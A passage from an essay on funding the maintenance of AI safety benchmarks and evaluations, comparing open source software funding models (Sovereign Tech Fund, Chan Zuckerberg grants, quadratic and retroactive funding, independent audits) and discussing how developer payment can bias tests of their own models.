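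*Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026), written by a data scientist at the agency, reports that the fund had provided €39 million to more than 110 projects by November 2026. The fund pays through service contracts with agreed milestones, so the agency can specify work that other rewards don't encourage. Its contract with curl, for example, covered fixing 122 known bugs.

People from funded projects told Lührsen and colleagues that this was unusual. One said developers had been able to spend three months clearing up old bug reports, whereas companies wanted new features quickly. Another said accessibility for disabled users had attracted almost no investment in 15 years. The researchers interviewed 18 representatives of funded projects and don't describe their study as a formal evaluation. They warn that projects may hesitate to criticise a funder they depend on.

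One project in the interviews had used its contract money to keep everyone on, and when the contract ended it had to find €300,000 a year to continue. People at another thought that its improvements, especially to documentation, would last as long as the project kept up with updates. A two-year contract can pay for a good manual and automatic tests that remain useful for years, but not for the reviewing needed in year three.

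The best attempt to measure the fund's effect is Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*. It covers 12 code repositories from four projects in the fund's first round. For each, a statistical model used the histories of 62 similar but unfunded repositories to estimate what would have happened without the money. The difference between that estimate and what did happen is the estimated effect of funding:

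| Measure | Estimated effect | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New problem reports and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Accepted pull requests | +176% | 0.04 |
| Changes to the code | +144% | 0.006 |
| New pull requests | +138% | 0.04 |
| Problem reports and requests closed | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| New versions released | −48% | 0.06 |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the funding made no difference. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant.)

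Domenech Burin concludes that the fund gets more work out of existing contributors but doesn't attract new ones or clear the backlog faster. The conclusion about the backlog is too strong. The model estimates that funded projects closed more than twice as many reports as they would have without funding, but there were too few projects to rule out chance. Also, only one of the four contracts, curl's, was mainly for clearing a backlog, and curl is just one of the 12 repositories.

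Even the significant results are rough. The estimates vary widely between projects, and the agency was measuring its own success. The paper also reports 54 quarters of pre-funding data for each repository, which can't be right if the data start in 2015 and funding began in 2022. The paper's analysis is still a better test than a list of finished tasks, because it tries to estimate what the projects would have done without funding.

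A stronger comparison would use projects that the agency shortlisted but couldn't afford. Domenech Burin wanted to make this comparison, but the applicants hadn't agreed to let researchers use their data. Any AI safety funder could avoid this problem by asking for permission on the application form.

The agency now plans to choose different measures for each contract. For curl it looks at closed reports, and for a project with a security contract, at security practices. Domenech Burin notes that much of the data comes from a free service with a single, underfunded maintainer, so the evaluation has the same weakness as the software it evaluates.

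The agency also pays individual maintainers through a fellowship. One of the six people in the 2025 pilot, hugovk, used the time to prepare new versions of Python, train other people and support the community (*I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*). A fellowship suits this work better than a milestone contract because tasks such as answering newcomers' questions can't be specified in advance.

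### Grants for scientific software

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, has paid for software that biomedical researchers use. Since 2019 its software programme has made 193 grants totalling $51.8 million, an average of about $268,000. The foundation chose projects that many scientists already relied on, and the projects could spend the money on documentation, training and community work as well as code.

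The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's Essential Open Source Software program comes closer than most software funding to the situation of academic benchmark authors. In its report *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, maintainers of mature projects say they can usually handle the technical problems but want help managing their projects, keeping them going and finding contributors. A funder that pays only for research staff would leave much of this need unmet.

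The evidence of results comes mostly from grantees' own reports. Nearly half described working with other open source projects, and more than half said the grant was key to involving people from underrepresented groups, translating documentation or reaching new users. Grant leaders, however, did not become more diverse from one funding round to the next. Funded projects followed good software practices relatively often, but the foundation had picked well-established projects, which may have done so anyway. The review shows that scientists will use money for neglected work when a funder allows it, but it doesn't measure how much of that work would have happened without the grants.

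The four programmes compare as follows:

| | Who pays | Who chooses | What it buys | Usual length | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | Technology companies | Backers, with expert advice | Developers and audits | Not disclosed | One project before and after |
| Alpha-Omega | Technology and AI companies | The fund and its donors | Security staff and audits | Six months, renewable, for resident engineers | Counts of work done |
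| Sovereign Tech Fund | German government | Agency staff | Named maintenance and development tasks | Six months to two years | Four projects compared with unfunded ones |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | A philanthropy | The philanthropy | Code, documentation and community work | One or two years | Grantees' reports |

### Small donations and quadratic funding

A funder can let a crowd decide who gets the money instead of appointing someone to choose. GitHub Sponsors, the donation scheme discussed earlier, lets donors choose developers to support but doesn't tie the money to a task or a period, and developers who received it did less community work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined 22,515 sponsorships in a 2022 paper and found that most recipients got less than they had hoped for. Sponsorship raised their activity slightly, but not for long. It is therefore unlikely to be a good way to pay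 for two years of repairs, though it may encourage people who would do the work anyway.

Part of the problem is that each donor can leave the giving to others. Quadratic funding is a matching scheme designed to correct this. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in 2018 with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. If donor $i$ gives $c_i$, the project receives

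$$F=\left(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

and a central fund pays the difference between $F$ and the donations. A hundred gifts of £1 yield £10,000, of which the fund pays £9,900. One gift of £100 yields only £100, and the fund pays nothing.

The formula works by making each small gift bring in much more than its own value. If donor $i$ gives slightly more, the project's income rises, per extra pound, by

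$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial c_i}=\frac{\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}}{\sqrt{c_i}}$$

The donor will keep giving until another pound produces only a pound's worth of personal benefit. If $MB_i$ is what one more pound of project income is worth to that donor, this happens when

$$MB_i=\frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}}$$

Summed over all the donors, the right-hand side equals 1, so the last pound of the project's income is worth exactly one pound to the donors as a group. This is the condition for supplying a public good efficiently. In the earlier example of 100 users and a £50 hour of maintenance, half a penny from each user would be enough, because the fund would add the remaining £49.50.

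This result requires a fund that never runs out and donors who act independently and know what the project is worth to them. Real funds have a fixed amount of money, so they scale down all the matches.

Quadratic funding also requires each donor to be a different person. Someone who divides a gift of £$C$ equally among $k$ accounts gets £$kC$ for the project, so a dishonest project owner can turn £100 into £10,000 with 100 fake identities. If the fund is limited, honest projects lose money. Suppose a fund has £5,000 and an honest project has 50 real donors who give £1 each. The project is entitled to a match of £2,450, which the fund can pay in full. If the dishonest project joins, it is entitled to £9,900, which is the £10,000 minus the owner's own £100. The fund then has to scale both matches down, and the dishonest project gets about £4,010 and the honest one about £990.

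A project owner can also collude with real people, by asking 100 friends to give £1 each and promising each of them £2 back. With a full match, the owner keeps £9,800.

Gitcoin, a website that has run quadratic funding rounds since 2019, mostly for projects connected with Ethereum, has had to defend itself against both tricks. It scores donors on evidence that they are real people, such as established accounts on other websites. It has also used versions of the formula that reduce the match when the same people give to the same projects. These defences make cheating harder, but they can penalise honest donors who know one another and have similar interests. Much of the AI safety community fits that description, and a few dozen people in it might well support the same handful of projects.

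Gitcoin's rounds have also rewarded popularity. In early 2020, one of the largest matches in the media category went to a person for their activity on Twitter. A maintainer who replaces outdated software libraries is unlikely to attract as many donors. Inspect Evals might do better because it has many users, but some of the most important are government institutes, whose staff may value the collection at work without wanting to donate to it themselves.

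### Prizes and payment afterwards

Prizes and retroactive funding both pay for results rather than proposals. A prize organiser announces in advance what will win, while in retroactive funding, judges review finished work and pay for whatever proved useful. Retroactive funding avoids having to predict which projects will succeed. A badly chosen rule also does less damage, because nobody knows the exact rule while doing the work. By contrast, the prizes for Humanity's Last Exam helped fill it with questions that had wrong answer keys.

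In both cases contributors bear the risk that their work will earn nothing. Suppose a repair takes £1,000 worth of somebody's time and the judges pay for half of all useful repairs. They have to pay £2,000 for each of those repairs to cover contributors' costs on average, and more to attract people who dislike risk. A salaried professor can wait for the judges' decision, but someone between jobs may not be able to, however good their repairs are. Anthony Duong took a similar risk by working on Inspect without pay. Investors could take on the risk by paying contributors upfront in return for a share of any later award, but they would expect a profit.

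The cryptocurrency network Optimism has run the largest trial of retroactive funding. In the round that ended in January 2024, it divided 30 million of its tokens, worth roughly $100 million at the time, among 501 projects. Voters had to compare more than 600 candidates, far more than anyone could examine properly. In the next round, Optimism asked them to choose which metrics should count instead of judging each project. This reduced their work but brought back the problem of rewarding only what can be measured.

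Retroactive payment is more promising when success is easy to check. A funder could hold back 10% of every grant for a new evaluation and pay it two years after release if the evaluation still ran and its authors had answered reports of errors. On a $300,000 grant that would be $30,000, enough to give a research group a reason to assign someone to maintenance. If the original authors had lost interest, the funder could pay whoever had taken over.

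### What AI safety funders buy

AI safety has several large funders, but their public calls have mostly been for new research. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The companies and several philanthropists provided the money for outside researchers working on subjects such as new evaluations and red-teaming methods. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. It also invited proposals for better tests of AI capabilities. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project, whose partners included AWS and Anthropic, with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe and under control.

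A successful research grant may leave behind another benchmark that somebody has to maintain. The same funders have paid for some maintenance, but not much. The UK institute's contract for Inspect Evals was worth £53,000 for three months. At that rate, a year of maintenance would cost about 1.4% of the Alignment Project's initial budget. Alignment research may deserve far more money than maintenance, but the comparison suggests that a large funder could afford to maintain a shared collection if it considered this part of its job.

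Funders can divide the work, as they have in software security. The Eclipse Foundation (2025), which looks after hundreds of open source projects, used Alpha-Omega's money for its continuing security operations and a Sovereign Tech Fund contract to build new tools. AI safety has plenty of potential funders for new tools but is short of funders who will pay for operations year after year.

### Matching the money to the work

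*Repair* needs people who know the code and have time set aside for it. The experience of OpenSSL and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund suggests hiring developers or contracting them for specific tasks. Three full-time staff for Inspect Evals would have cost about £360,000 a year at the rates in its 2025 appeal, an ordinary sum for one of the fund's contracts. The contract should not pay per fix, since staff could then earn more by fixing trivial faults. It could instead require regular tests of the most popular evaluations and a reply to every serious report within a few days, with some hours reserved for surges in AI-written reports.

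*Independent checking* works best when authors don't choose their own checkers. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit, arranges security audits for open source projects. It helps decide what to examine, selects the auditors, follows up on repairs and publishes the findings. In OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), audits and their administration account for $2.8 million, or 87% of the audit programme's finances. In an audit OSTIF arranged for a new version of OpenSSL, the auditors found two flaws that the developers could fix before release.

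A similar body could hire experts to answer a random sample of a benchmark's questions without seeing the answer key. If 200 questions took an hour each at £100 an hour, the check would cost £20,000. If 15% of the key's answers were wrong, the estimated error rate would usually be within about five percentage points of that. That would be accurate enough to warn users, though finding every wrong answer would mean checking every question.

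*Neglected subjects* need a buyer who decides what is missing and seeks out people to supply it. An open call will attract few proposals for safety tests in Swahili if hardly anyone in AI safety speaks it. The German agency is a useful model here because it approaches projects that haven't applied and is willing to pay for work with little commercial value. A funder could pay fluent speakers a fixed fee to write tests and pay others to review them. Quadratic funding would be a poor choice because it favours causes with many donors, and small prizes might attract quick translations from English.

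Continuous editing, such as the AI Incident Database's, has no natural milestones. A fellowship or a permanent salary suits it better than a contract for a set number of reports, which would encourage editors to choose easy cases. Six-month terms are also too short for an editor to learn a set of definitions and apply them consistently. An endowment would provide the most security. If £1.5 million earned 4% a year above inflation, it would pay for a £60,000 post indefinitely. Donors might reasonably object that the same money could support five posts for five years, and that the database may not be the best source of incident records in 2040.

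In each of these cases, having more than one funder would reduce the harm if one left, provided the recipient didn't have to fill in different forms for each. A proposed European version of the German fund would pool money from governments, companies and the EU. Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) puts the minimum EU contribution at €350 million, or €50 million a year over a seven-year EU budget, and says this would not meet the whole need.

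### When developers pay for tests of their own models

AI developers are an obvious source of money for all this work, since they use many of the tests and can easily afford them. Their interests also match the public's in some areas. A company that runs OpenSSL on its own servers wants somebody to find the flaws, so corporate money for software security is fairly safe to accept. A company whose own model is being tested has more mixed motives, because it wants to know about dangerous faults, preferably before release, but may not want customers and regulators to know.

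A developer can influence a test without asking anyone to falsify a result. It can pay for tests of risks that its models handle well, decline to renew the contract of a tester who embarrasses it, or get early access to the questions. In December 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to much of it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that it did. But Epoch AI's late disclosure gave people a reason to doubt OpenAI's record score on the test, announced at the same time.

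There is good evidence from another industry that the way testers are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each one mattered.

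AI developers could pay for tests in the same way. Each would contribute to a common fund in proportion to its revenue, and a board with no members from these companies would choose the tests and assign the testers. The testers would get the same fee whatever they found, and would publish their results after giving the developer time to fix anything dangerous. A second team would repeat a sample of the tests.

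The AI Safety Fund has some of these features, since it pools money from rival companies and philanthropists and pays outside researchers. But developers founded and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so it is a poor choice to decide who should test them. A public institute is more independent of developers, though it too may need their permission to test a model before release.

A voluntary fund would also be vulnerable to developers leaving after a bad result. If it collected several years' contributions in advance, it could still pay testers after a developer left.
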